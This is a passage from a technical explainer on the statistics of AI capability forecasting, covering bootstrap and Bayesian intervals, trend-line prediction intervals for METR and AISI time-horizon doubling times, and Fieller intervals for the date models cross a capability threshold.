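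If 60% of redraws fall below the estimate, $z_0$ is 0.25, and the limits move from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the 7th and 99.3rd. A fuller version also corrects for a standard error that changes with the size of the estimate. Neither version does much to correct for having too few families. With six families and symmetric results, $z_0$ is close to zero and the interval remains about 70% as wide as it should be. The correction can make the interval worse at the edge of the test set, because with AISI's 1,000 redraws, the 99.3rd percentile depends on the seven largest horizons, which are the least reliable.

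### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model describes how the results arise and estimates all its parts together. For a single AI model, the chance $p_{ft}$ of passing task $t$ in family $f$ might follow

$$\ln\frac{p_{ft}}{1-p_{ft}}=\beta(\ln h-\ln t_{ft})+a_f+b_{ft},\qquad a_f\sim N(0,\sigma_F^2),\quad b_{ft}\sim N(0,\sigma_T^2),$$

where $t_{ft}$ is the task's length, and $a_f$ and $b_{ft}$ measure how much easier the family and the task are than their length suggests. The analyst gives each unknown, including $\sigma_F$, a prior. The computer then finds the combinations of values that are plausible given both the priors and the results, and the middle 95% of plausible horizons is the interval. The approach counts each kind of noise once. It can also include errors in the human times, and by fitting all AI models to the same tasks it accounts for the errors they share.

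AISI has built a software package for such analyses, HiBayES. According to its *Getting Started* guide, HiBayES reads log files from Inspect, the testing software that AISI developed and METR now uses. It also offers prior predictive checks, which simulate test results from the priors alone so that an analyst can see whether those results are believable.

Such checks matter because a prior that looks cautious may be extreme, which is obvious from simulated results but not from the prior's parameters. An analyst who wants to assume little about the family effects might set $\sigma_F$ to 10. For tasks of middling difficulty, this implies, before any data are used, that 77% of families will have success rates below 5% or above 95%. With $\sigma_F$ at 1.5, the share is only 5%.

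The prior for $\sigma_F$ matters most when there are few families. Even if an evaluator could observe six family effects exactly, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma_F$ would run from 0.62 to 2.45 times their standard deviation. With 80 families, it would run from 0.87 to 1.18 times. For a simple average of family scores, one standard prior that assumes little about the spread gives exactly the t interval, so a Bayesian analysis can automatically correct for having few families. A prior that favours small differences between families gives a narrower interval, which is justified only if other evidence, such as results from earlier test sets, supports that prior.

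Errors in task lengths pose the same difficulty. In the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one commenter warns that modeling those errors would be "very prior-driven" because the public data has only one human time per task. METR has more detailed records of individual human attempts, which would help with the tasks that people have completed. Many long tasks have only an estimated time, and for those an analyst would need outside evidence on how accurate such estimates are.

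A Bayesian interval for an AI model's time horizon always has an upper limit, even if the model passes every task, because the prior makes very long horizons implausible. An analyst can check how much of that limit comes from the data by refitting with a different prior. If the upper limit for a model like Claude Mythos Preview moved from 50 hours to 500, the test results would be compatible with either, and the published limit would mostly reflect the analyst's prior.

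## The trend across AI models and the scatter around it

A forecaster can plot each AI model's time horizon against its release date and draw a line through the points. The slope of the line is the pace of progress, but few AI models lie exactly on the line. A forecast of the next AI model's horizon can therefore be wrong either because the line is wrong or because that AI model is unusually strong or weak for its date.

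### Fitting the line

Let $x_i$ be the release date of AI model $i$ in months and $y_i$ the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, so that adding 1 to $y_i$ doubles the horizon. The trend is

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta x_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the number of doublings per month, $1/\beta$ is the doubling time, and the residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the AI model's distance from the line. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Its slope, and the usual estimate of the residuals' standard deviation $s$, are

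$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum\hat\varepsilon_i^2}{n-2}}.$$

The sum is divided by $n-2$ because a fitted line always runs closer to its own data points than the true line does.

Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to 12 frontier AI models, and it explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizon. They considered curves with more parameters, such as one in which the doubling time shrinks, but thought 12 AI models were too few to fit them reliably.

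### The line and the next AI model

At a date $x_0$, the standard error of the line and the standard error for a new AI model are

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{line}}=s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{new}}=s\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2}}.$$

The term $1/n$ comes from uncertainty about the line's level. The fraction comes from uncertainty about its slope and grows with distance from the middle of the data. The extra 1 in the second formula comes from the new AI model's residual, and more past data would not remove it.

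In an invented example, seven AI models are released at four-month intervals from month 0 to month 24. The fitted trend is one doubling every 5 months, or 0.2 doublings per month, and the residual standard deviation is 0.5 doublings. The average release date is month 12 and the sum of squared distances from it is 448, so the standard error of the slope is $0.5/\sqrt{448}$, or 0.024 doublings per month. With seven AI models and two fitted quantities, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.57 for a 95% interval. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.8 to 7.2 months.

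The forecasts have these 95% half-widths, in doublings:

| Months after the last AI model | Line | New AI model | Chance that a new AI model falls inside the line's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 89% |
| 24 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 92% |

Six months ahead, the new AI model's residual contributes 54% of the variance and uncertainty about the slope contributes 39%. The two contributions are equal about nine months after the last release, and by 24 months the residual contributes 25% and the slope 72%. Someone planning three years ahead therefore mainly needs a better estimate of the slope, while for plans a few months ahead it matters more to know how much AI models differ from one another.

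Many charts of capability trends show only the uncertainty band for the trend line. Suppose the line in the example is at 4 hours when the last AI model comes out. Six months later, it has risen to 9.2 hours, with a band from 4 to 21 hours, while the range for a new AI model is 2.7 to 31 hours. A reader who sees only the line's band would take a new model's 25-hour horizon as a sign of faster progress, although it is within the normal scatter for individual models.

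More data makes this mistake worse. With ten AI models at each of the seven dates instead of one, the trend line's uncertainty band six months ahead shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3 doublings, and only a little over 40% of new AI models would fall inside it.

The length of the period matters as much as the number of AI models. If the seven AI models had come out over 12 months instead of 24, the standard error of the slope would double, and the interval for the doubling time would run from 3.1 to 12.7 months. A trend fitted only to the latest year or two therefore needs a much wider interval than a trend fitted to the same number of AI models over a longer period.

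The first and last AI models have the most influence on the slope. If the last horizon in the example is one doubling too high, the fitted doubling time falls from 5 months to 4.4, and the forecast for two years later rises by 1.1 doublings. The same error in the middle AI model's horizon doesn't change the slope.

The newest model's time horizon is usually the least certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, released two months before. But the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and he concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

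### Simulating the next result

The formulas assume a straight line and independent residuals with a bell-curve distribution. A simulation can relax these assumptions, and it produces a whole predictive distribution:

1. Create a new dataset by redrawing from the old one.
2. Fit a line to the new dataset.
3. Extend the line to the date of interest.
4. Add a randomly drawn residual to represent the new AI model's distance from the line.
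5. Repeat thousands of times and collect the results.

A forecaster who forgets step 4 gets the band for the line.

In step 1, one can redraw either AI models or residuals. Redrawing AI models means picking seven from the original seven with replacement, keeping each one's date and horizon together. This allows the scatter to be larger at some dates than at others. But there are only 1,716 different combinations, and about 10% of redraws leave out both the first and the last AI model, so the AI models they include span at most 16 months.

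Redrawing residuals keeps the seven dates, takes the line's value at each, and adds a residual picked at random from the fit, so every redraw covers the full 24 months. This method assumes that the line has the right shape and that any AI model could have had any of the residuals. The second assumption fails if recent horizons are much noisier than old ones. With so few AI models, redrawing residuals usually gives steadier results than redrawing AI models, but the latter is a useful check on whether one of them determines the slope.

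Either way, the simple version gives intervals that are too narrow. The residuals from a line fitted to seven points are on average $\sqrt{5/7}$, or 85%, as large as the true ones. The simulation also treats the size of the scatter as known, although seven AI models leave it very uncertain. In the example, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 doublings. With redrawn residuals, the two faults together shrink the interval for a new AI model six months ahead from 1.8 doublings to 1.1, about 64% of its proper width, and reduce its coverage to about 84%.

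The remedy is to draw a new standard deviation in every repetition,

$$\sigma^*=s\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{\chi^2_{n-2}}},$$

where $\chi^2_{n-2}$ is a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The forecaster then draws both the line and the new residual from bell curves scaled by $\sigma^*$. This reproduces the formula's interval exactly. The forecaster can then add features that the formula can't handle, such as a chance that the slope changes next year.

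### Measurement error and real differences

An AI model can lie above the line because it is really more capable than others of its date or because its test result was lucky. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2=\tau^2+v,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the real differences and $v$ is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose that measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. The residual standard deviation of 0.5 in the example then implies real differences of 0.3, since $0.5^2=0.3^2+0.4^2$.

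A forecaster who simulates new test results for an AI model and then adds a full residual counts measurement error twice, because the residual already includes it. The standard deviation for a single AI model becomes $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.4^2}=0.64$ instead of 0.5, which is 28% too large. The forecaster can avoid this by using full residuals without separate test noise, or by simulating the test noise and adding only the real differences between models.

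A forecast should include measurement error if a safety policy refers to a measured score, but not if the question is how much damage an AI model could do, because luck on the test doesn't affect that. In the example, the 95% half-width for the next AI model's true horizon, six months ahead, is about 1.4 doublings, compared with 1.8 for its measured horizon.

The published intervals for single AI models can't be used directly as $v$ in the formula, because they include errors that all the models share from being tested on the same tasks. METR's results show how much this matters. Kwa and colleagues give horizons for seven AI models released between March 2024 and April 2025, from 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 110 minutes for o3. A least-squares line through these horizons has a doubling time of 106 days, with a 95% interval of 90 to 131 days, accounting only for scatter around the line.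 The residual standard deviation is 0.25 doublings, or less than a month of progress.

Yet METR's intervals for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 imply measurement errors of 0.45 to 0.54 doublings each. If those errors were independent, the scatter around the trend would be at least that large. It is smaller, so most of the error is probably shared across AI models, which shifts the whole line without adding scatter. Some of the error may also change steadily with date, which would tilt the line without showing up in the residuals. With only seven AI models, the true scatter could be as high as 0.6 doublings, so the data don't support a firmer conclusion.

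When measurement errors differ in size, the fit should give less weight to the noisier results. The standard weight is $1/(\tau^2+v_i)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of real differences between AI models around the trend and $v_i$ is the squared standard error of model $i$'s result. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.95 doublings. If $\tau$ is 0.3 doublings, Claude Opus 4.6 would get a quarter of the weight of a model with a standard error of 0.4. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that weighting made little difference to their slope, but their data didn't include any AI model so close to the limit of the test.

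### AI models that resemble one another

Developers often release several versions of one AI model. Kwa and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both o1-preview and o1. Versions built on the same base model tend to lie on the same side of the trend.

Suppose that each of the seven AI models in the example has a sibling released in the same month, and that the residuals within each pair have a correlation of 0.8. Treating the 14 models as independent gives a 95% interval of 4.2 to 6.1 months for the doubling time. The correct interval is 3.9 to 7.0 months, only slightly narrower than the 3.8 to 7.2 months from the original seven alone. In this simple case, averaging each pair before fitting the line avoids this error.

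Differences between developers can bias the slope itself. Suppose that one developer made the first four AI models and another made the last three, and that the second developer's models are always half a doubling better than the first developer's would be at the same date. The fitted doubling time becomes 4.4 months instead of 5, because the fit includes the difference between developers as if it were progress over time.

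Giving each developer its own level removes the bias, but the slope then depends only on comparisons among each developer's own releases, and the interval widens to between 3.0 and 14.5 months. METR's early data has this pattern because all the pre-2024 AI models in the original study came from OpenAI, and the first from Anthropic dates from March 2024.

Training methods also spread from one developer to another. When several developers adopt a better method within a few months, their AI models rise above the old trend together, which makes the residuals serially correlated. If each residual in the example has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, the true standard error of the slope is 24% larger than with independent residuals. The fitted line also follows some of these shared deviations, so the residuals understate the scatter around the true trend.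 The usual formula then gives a standard error only about 63% as large as the true one.

Seven AI models are too few to show reliably whether the residuals are correlated, so forecasters have to judge from what they know about the AI models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the two newest frontier AI models in Lyptus's hacking study both lay above its fitted trends. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Several AI models in a row above a trend line may reflect a shared improvement or a faster trend, but one or two are too few to tell which.

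Serial correlation helps with near-term forecasts. If the latest AI model is 0.8 doublings above the trend line and the correlation between successive models' deviations from the line is 0.5, the best guess is that the next model will be 0.4 doublings above it.

In the extreme case, each AI model starts from where the last one ended, so the gain from a lucky breakthrough is never lost. The horizon then follows a random walk with an upward drift. If releases are four months apart and the gain between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the 95% interval two years ahead extends 4.5 doublings on either side of the central forecast, compared with 2.6 for independent residuals around a line. Seven data points are rarely enough to tell which description is right.

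Kwa and colleagues considered more elaborate random-process models and noted that these often produce large uncertainties. They thought that might be appropriate for a long-term prediction interval, but did not build one.

### Which AI models enter the fit

Evaluators usually fit the trend to the most capable AI models of each period, as AISI and Kwa and colleagues do. This makes sense for a forecast of danger, since the most capable model will reach a threshold first, but the highest of several measured scores tends to overstate a model's capability because it is partly due to luck.

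If the number of candidates stays the same, luck raises the whole line without changing its slope. But more developers now compete at the frontier than in 2019. Suppose the number of candidates per release date grows from one to eight over the 24 months of the example. With a scatter of 0.5 doublings, the best of eight is on average 0.7 doublings above a typical AI model. If this advantage builds up steadily, it cuts the fitted doubling time from 5 months to about 4.4. To the extent that the scatter is real, the best AI models have improved faster than typical ones, but any part of the advantage that comes from measurement error is a bias.

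The scatter among record-setters also understates the scatter among other AI models. Scores for the best of eight AI models vary only about 61% as much as scores for a single AI model. A prediction interval from a fit to record-setters applies to the next record-setter, but not necessarily to the next release.

Evaluators also do not test every AI model. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff time and prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about risk. In mid-2026, METR had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

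Unreleased AI models can change the estimate too. METR's estimate of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic comes from a benchmark index, while an earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to the new estimate including AI models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi argues that the public AI models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of pace before or after, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

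A jump and a steeper slope imply very different forecasts, and a forecaster outside the company could not have seen the data needed to tell them apart. METR judges the speed-up to be between 1.3 and 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### Published doubling times

The table converts the main estimates to months. Those from METR and Kwa and colleagues are for software tasks and the 50% horizon, unless otherwise noted. METR gives only total numbers of frontier AI models, so the counts since 2023 are those totals minus the three older models.

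| Study | AI models released | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 12 | 6.8 | 5.5 to 7.9 |
| Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizon | 2019 to 2025 | 12 | 6.7 | not given |
| METR, old tasks | since 2019 | 17 | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.3 |
| METR, old tasks | since 2023 | 14 | 5.4 | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| METR, old tasks | since 2024 | not given | 3.6 | not given |
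| METR, new tasks (old before 2023) | since 2019 | 14 | 6.5 | not given |
| METR, new tasks | since 2023 | 11 | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| METR, new tasks | since 2024 | not given | 2.9 | not given |
| AISI, METR's 80% horizons | since o1-preview (2024) | not given | 4.2 | not given |
| AISI, hacking, 80% horizon | since late 2024 | not given | 4.7 | not given |
| Peters, hacking | to mid-2025 | not given | about 5 | not given |
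| Lyptus, hacking | since 2019 | 15 tested | 9.8 | not given |
| Lyptus, hacking | since 2024 | 12 tested | 5.7 | not given |

None of the intervals in the table is a prediction interval for a new AI model. Kwa and colleagues calculated the first, 166 to 240 days around an estimate of 207, by resampling task families, tasks and runs while keeping the same 12 AI models. The interval therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a different 12 models would have given a different slope.

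The size of this omission follows from the fit. In a regression on $n$ AI models, the standard error of the slope, as a share of the slope, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2(n-2)}}.$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.96 and 12 AI models, the relative standard error of the slope is 6.5%, which gives a 95% interval of 14% in either direction, compared with about 19% for the published interval. If all the scatter came from real differences between AI models, the combined uncertainty would be $\sqrt{0.19^2+0.14^2}$, or about 24%, whereas if it were all measurement error, the published interval would already include it. Leaving real differences between models out of the published interval therefore has only a modest effect on the uncertainty of the six-year trend.

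The starting date makes a larger difference. On METR's new tasks, the estimated doubling time is 197 days for AI models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The 89-day estimate implies the fastest progress, but it covers the shortest period and has no published uncertainty interval.

Progress may well have sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But people who start a new trend line where the points seem to turn upwards will tend to find acceleration, even in random scatter. Kwa and colleagues recommend change-point analysis, which tests whether a bend is larger than one would expect to find by chance when searching the data for the best place to put it.

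Part of the acceleration may also come from the scale. According to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI models, so steady gains in ability would carry the models through that range quickly. The leading models crossed it during 2024.

METR's new estimates for two later AI models fit this explanation. The horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, a doubling every 113 days. That is slower than a doubling every 89 days, but comparing two noisy horizons gives only weak evidence. METR's change of tasks also shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The new estimate is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. However, METR notes that this interval describes a completely new set of tasks, while the two sets overlap heavily,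 so the agreement is less reassuring.

AISI tested how much its trend depends on single AI models by leaving out one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is not a confidence interval, because each refit keeps all but one of the same AI models. The jackknife turns such refits into a standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i\big(\hat\beta_{(i)}-\bar\beta\big)^2},$$

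where $\hat\beta_{(i)}$ is the slope without AI model $i$ and $\bar\beta$ is the average of these slopes. AISI's two extremes alone imply a standard error of at least about 13% of the slope. A 95% interval would therefore run from roughly 3.7 to 6.3 months or be wider still. AISI's own estimate from November 2025 was 8 months, and it fell to 4.7 within three months.

The figures for hacking also depend on which AI models are included and how they are tested. Lyptus's trend since 2019 includes only three AI models from before 2024 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), and these largely determine its slope. Lyptus's 15 AI models also include open-weight ones such as GLM-5, which was 5.7 months behind the frontier. The Decoder reports that raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, the same as half the width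 of the six-month prediction interval in the example.

Estimates from different studies should not be combined into one trend line. Peters found a time horizon of 6 minutes for the best AI models in mid-2025, using one run per task and human completion times that relied heavily on AI assistance. Lyptus, which extended his work, measured about 3 hours for AI models released in early 2026. If the horizon had doubled every 5 months, it would have grown from 6 minutes to less than 20 over that period. Most of the gap between the two results probably comes from differences in tasks, human completion times and test conditions.

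Random errors in human times seem to matter less for the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through METR's calculation, including failed human attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The intervals for single horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a bias that would change the doubling time but that he could not test.

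Kwa and colleagues found a similar bias on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with estimated completion times. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for AI models from 2024. When they paid people to do four of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, the work took between 8 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the time for easy issues lowers the horizons of weak AI models but hardly affects those of strong ones, so the trend looks steeper than it is.

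## From a trend to the date a threshold is crossed

A safety team needs a range of dates when models might reach a chosen horizon, but a prediction interval gives a range of horizons for a chosen date. Finding the range of dates takes a separate calculation, because the date depends on one uncertain number divided by another.

### Why the range of dates is lopsided

Let $y^*$ be the base-2 logarithm of the threshold. In the notation used for the trend, the fitted line reaches it at

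$$\hat x^*=\bar x+\frac{y^*-\bar y}{\hat\beta}.$$

The time from the average release date of past AI models to the crossing is the number of doublings between the average model and the threshold, divided by the number of doublings per month. Suppose seven models have an average release date of month 12 and a last release in month 24, capability doubles every 5 months, and the threshold is 7.2 doublings above the average. The trend line then crosses the threshold in month 48. If the true pace is 0.25 doublings per month instead of 0.2, the crossing comes about 7 months earlier. If it is 0.15, the crossing comes 12 months later. Overestimating the pace therefore causes a larger error in the date than underestimating it by the same amount.

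Fieller's method, which the British statistician Edgar Fieller developed in work on the strength of insulin, deals with both uncertain quantities at once. Like the Wilson interval, it tests every candidate value and keeps those that the data can't rule out. If the true line crosses the threshold at date $x$, the fitted line's height at $x$ should differ from $y^*$ only by sampling error. The method therefore keeps $x$ if

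$$\big|\bar y+\hat\beta(x-\bar x)-y^*\big|\;\le\; t\,s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S}},\qquad S=\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2,$$

where $t$ is the multiplier from the t distribution, 2.57 for seven AI models. On a chart, the interval starts where the upper edge of the line's 95% band reaches the threshold and ends where the lower edge does. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its solutions are the two limits. With $d=y^*-\bar y$ and $A=\hat\beta^2-t^2s^2/S$, they are

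$$x=\bar x+\frac{\hat\beta d\;\pm\; t\,s\sqrt{d^2/S+A/n}}{A}.$$

For the example, the 95% interval runs from month 39 to month 64, which is 9 months before the central date and 16 months after it. Two common shortcuts give different answers:

| Method | 95% interval for the line's crossing |
|---|---|
| Start from the line in month 24 and vary only the doubling time | month 42 to 58 |
| Divide the line's standard error in month 48 by the slope | month 37 to 59 |
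| Fieller | month 39 to 64 |

Varying only the doubling time ignores uncertainty about the trend's current level. A line that is too steep is usually also too high at the end of the data, so the two errors add up. Dividing by the slope gives a range of about the right width but makes it symmetric, so its latest date is too early.

The late limit is very sensitive to how well the data determine the slope. Suppose that the seven AI models had come out over a shorter period, also ending in month 24, with the same slope and scatter:

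| Period covered by the seven releases | 95% interval for the line's crossing |
|---|---|
| 24 months | month 39 to 64 |
| 12 months | month 37 to 95 |
| 7 months | month 34, with no upper limit |

In the last row, the 95% interval for the slope includes zero, which makes $A$ negative. The data are then compatible with a flat trend that never reaches the threshold. The formula also allows dates more than 50 years in the past, which belong to falling trends. A forecaster who simulates crossing dates will have the same problem, because a few simulated lines will cross centuries from now or never. Those lines can make the average date meaningless, so the forecaster should report percentiles and the share of lines that never cross.

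### The first AI model to cross

Fieller's interval is for the date when the trend line crosses the threshold. The first AI model to reach the threshold can do so earlier, if it is above the line, or later, if no model is released when the line crosses. Which is more likely depends on how many AI models are released.

To isolate this effect, suppose that we know the line exactly and that it reaches the threshold in month 48. New AI models scatter around it independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, or two and a half months of progress:

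| Releases | Chance that an AI model crosses before month 48 | Median month of first crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One every four months | 6% | 48 |
| One a month | 58% | 47 |
| Four a month | 97% | 45 |

Scatter around the trend line brings the first crossing forward by only a few months, even when releases are frequent, because few AI models are more than two standard deviations above the line. A forecast that combines monthly releases with uncertainty about the line gives a 10% chance of a first crossing by roughly month 41, compared with month 42 or 43 for the line alone. The gap would grow in proportion to the scatter.

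These figures assume that the trend line describes typical AI models. If evaluators fitted it to the best model of each period, the line already includes some of the advantage of having many candidates, and adding the full advantage would count that part twice. Closely related releases also add less to this advantage than unrelated ones.

### METR's forecast of one-month tasks

The best-known crossing date comes from Kwa and colleagues, who extended their 2025 trend to a 50% horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at work such as writing large applications, founding companies and making new scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long new employees take to start being useful,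 so an AI model with that horizon might learn the context of a job as an employee does. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

To see how uncertain the date was, they altered the data at random 10,000 times for each of several sources of error and recorded the date that each altered dataset implied:

| Source of error | What they altered |
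|---|---|
| Tasks | Redrew the tasks |
| Runs | Redrew the runs |
| AI models | Redrew the AI models in the trend |
| Weighting and regularization | Tried ten combinations of settings, with and without lower weights for tasks in large families |
| Human times | Multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied |

They also combined these sources, once for the whole trend since 2019 and once for only the AI models of 2024 and 2025. The combined forecast for the whole trend had a central date of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but its introduction ends it in mid-2031.

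Under the 2024–2025 trend, about half the probability fell in late 2026 and 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that forecast because it used only seven AI models. An earlier version of the analysis, which used six models for this trend, put about half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, and put the central date for the whole trend in late 2029. A modest revision of the data therefore moved both forecasts by several months.

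The two-year interval is narrow for a forecast more than four years ahead because the forecast assumes a steady trend. Given Kwa and colleagues' data, a doubling time much longer than eight months was unlikely. The threshold is about eight doublings above the 39-minute horizon of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. At 218 days per doubling, eight doublings take 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the threshold would be crossed another 4.8 years later, whereas if o1's true horizon were half the estimate, the delay would be only 0.6 years.

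Several rows of the analysis test less than their labels suggest. Random factors that are independent for each task partly cancel out, whereas a bias that affects all long tasks does not. The regularization settings did not include zero penalty, the setting METR adopted in 2026.

Kwa and colleagues state that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from whether the results carry over to real work, neither of which the chart includes. If "most" means more than half of the variance, and these omitted errors are independent of the others, an 80% interval that included them would be at least 1.4 times as wide, or nearly three years. They name three possible causes of a change in the trend, and expected only one of them, limits on computing power, to slow it. They thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, which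 is well short of the one-month threshold, so the trend could change before reaching it.

### Trends that fit the past equally well

The forecast also assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss tested four curves for how ability rises over time, using METR's newer task set and his item-response model. A linear curve gives steady doubling, and a quadratic curve makes each doubling faster than the last. A power-law curve can bend either way, though it bent upwards when fitted to the data, and a saturating curve levels off.

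All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results that they had not used differed by at most about six points, and their errors in predicted success rates were nearly identical. They gave these dates for a 50% horizon:

| Curve | One month of work (95% interval) | 125 years of work (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
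| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The scores help little in choosing a curve for a forecast. They measure how well each curve fills in missing results for AI models already in the data, and all four curves fit those AI models closely. The curves could score equally well and still differ greatly on AI models released three years later. Moss concludes that the choice depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. He also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed his prior for that date.

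A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour the linear curve or a power law that bends only slightly. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores differed by at most about three points. None of the smooth curves fitted a visible bend in 2024 well, so forecasters who use the longer record must also choose between one curve for the whole period and separate trends before and after the bend.

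Choosing how many years of data to use has a similar effect. METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is almost exactly five doublings short of 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at the rate METR found since 2019, it will reach 167 hours in about July 2028. It would get there in September 2027 at the rate since 2023, and in February 2027 at the rate since 2024.

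A forecaster who can't choose between curves can give each a weight and combine their distributions. If curve $i$ has weight $w_i$, an average date of $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the combined distribution has average $\bar\mu=\sum w_i\mu_i$ and variance

$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The second part of the uncertainty comes from the difference between the curves. If we give the linear and quadratic curves equal weight for the 125-year threshold and treat Moss's intervals as coming from roughly normal distributions, the combined 95% interval runs from about October 2028 to July 2033. That is nearly five years, compared with 28 months for the linear curve alone and 44 months for the quadratic. About three quarters of the combined variance comes from the difference between the curves. For the one-month threshold, which is much closer to the data,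 the share is a little over half.

The average of the combined distribution is about April 2031, which is before the linear curve's interval begins and late in the quadratic curve's interval. Neither curve makes that date especially likely, so a forecaster should show the whole distribution instead of its average. Even a small weight on a curve that levels off has a large effect on the late end of the distribution. With a 10% weight on the saturating curve, the trend has roughly a 10% chance of never reaching the threshold, so the distribution has no 95th percentile.

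The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. For an 80% success rate, Moss calculated dates with both the typical horizon and the shorter marginal one. Using the marginal horizon delays the linear curve's one-month date by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. It delays the quadratic curve's date by only 11 months, because that curve bends upwards and covers the extra distance faster. Moss acknowledges that all these intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

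### Where the threshold lies

A forecaster who is unsure which horizon is dangerous has another uncertain quantity in the numerator. If $\sigma_*$ is the standard deviation of the threshold in doublings, and its error is independent of the trend's, the variance of the date is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{line}}^2+\sigma_*^2}{\hat\beta^2}.$$

In the seven-model example, the 80% interval for when the trend line crosses the chosen horizon is 13 months wide. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure that the dangerous level lies within a factor of four of that horizon, which is two doublings, or ten months, in each direction. The 80% interval for when models reach the dangerous level is then about 24 months wide, and more test results would remove little of the extra width.

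Some disagreements are much larger than a factor of four. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will be able to do all of an AI developer's coding, and it has to guess what horizon such an AI would need. Moss uses 125 years of work as the group's figure. Going from one month to 125 years takes more than ten doublings, or nearly four years on his linear curve. Revising the guess moves the forecast even without new test results. Lowering it from 125 years to 10 would bring the date forward by about 16 months on that curve.

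Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such guesses with a structured estimate for hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For one attack scenario, nine security experts estimated how these quantities would change if AI models could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

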